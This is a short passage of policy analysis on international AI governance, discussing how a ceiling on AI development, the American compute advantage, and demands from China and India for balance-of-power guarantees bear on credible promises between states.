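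A ceiling on development would make these promises easier to believe, since a leader that stops is less likely to become far stronger than everyone else. But it would not remove the American advantage in compute, and Aarne and Petrie expect states that are behind to prefer guarantees about the balance of power over promises to respect their sovereignty. China might therefore ask for limits on American chips as well as American models. India would need assurances from China as well as from the United States.
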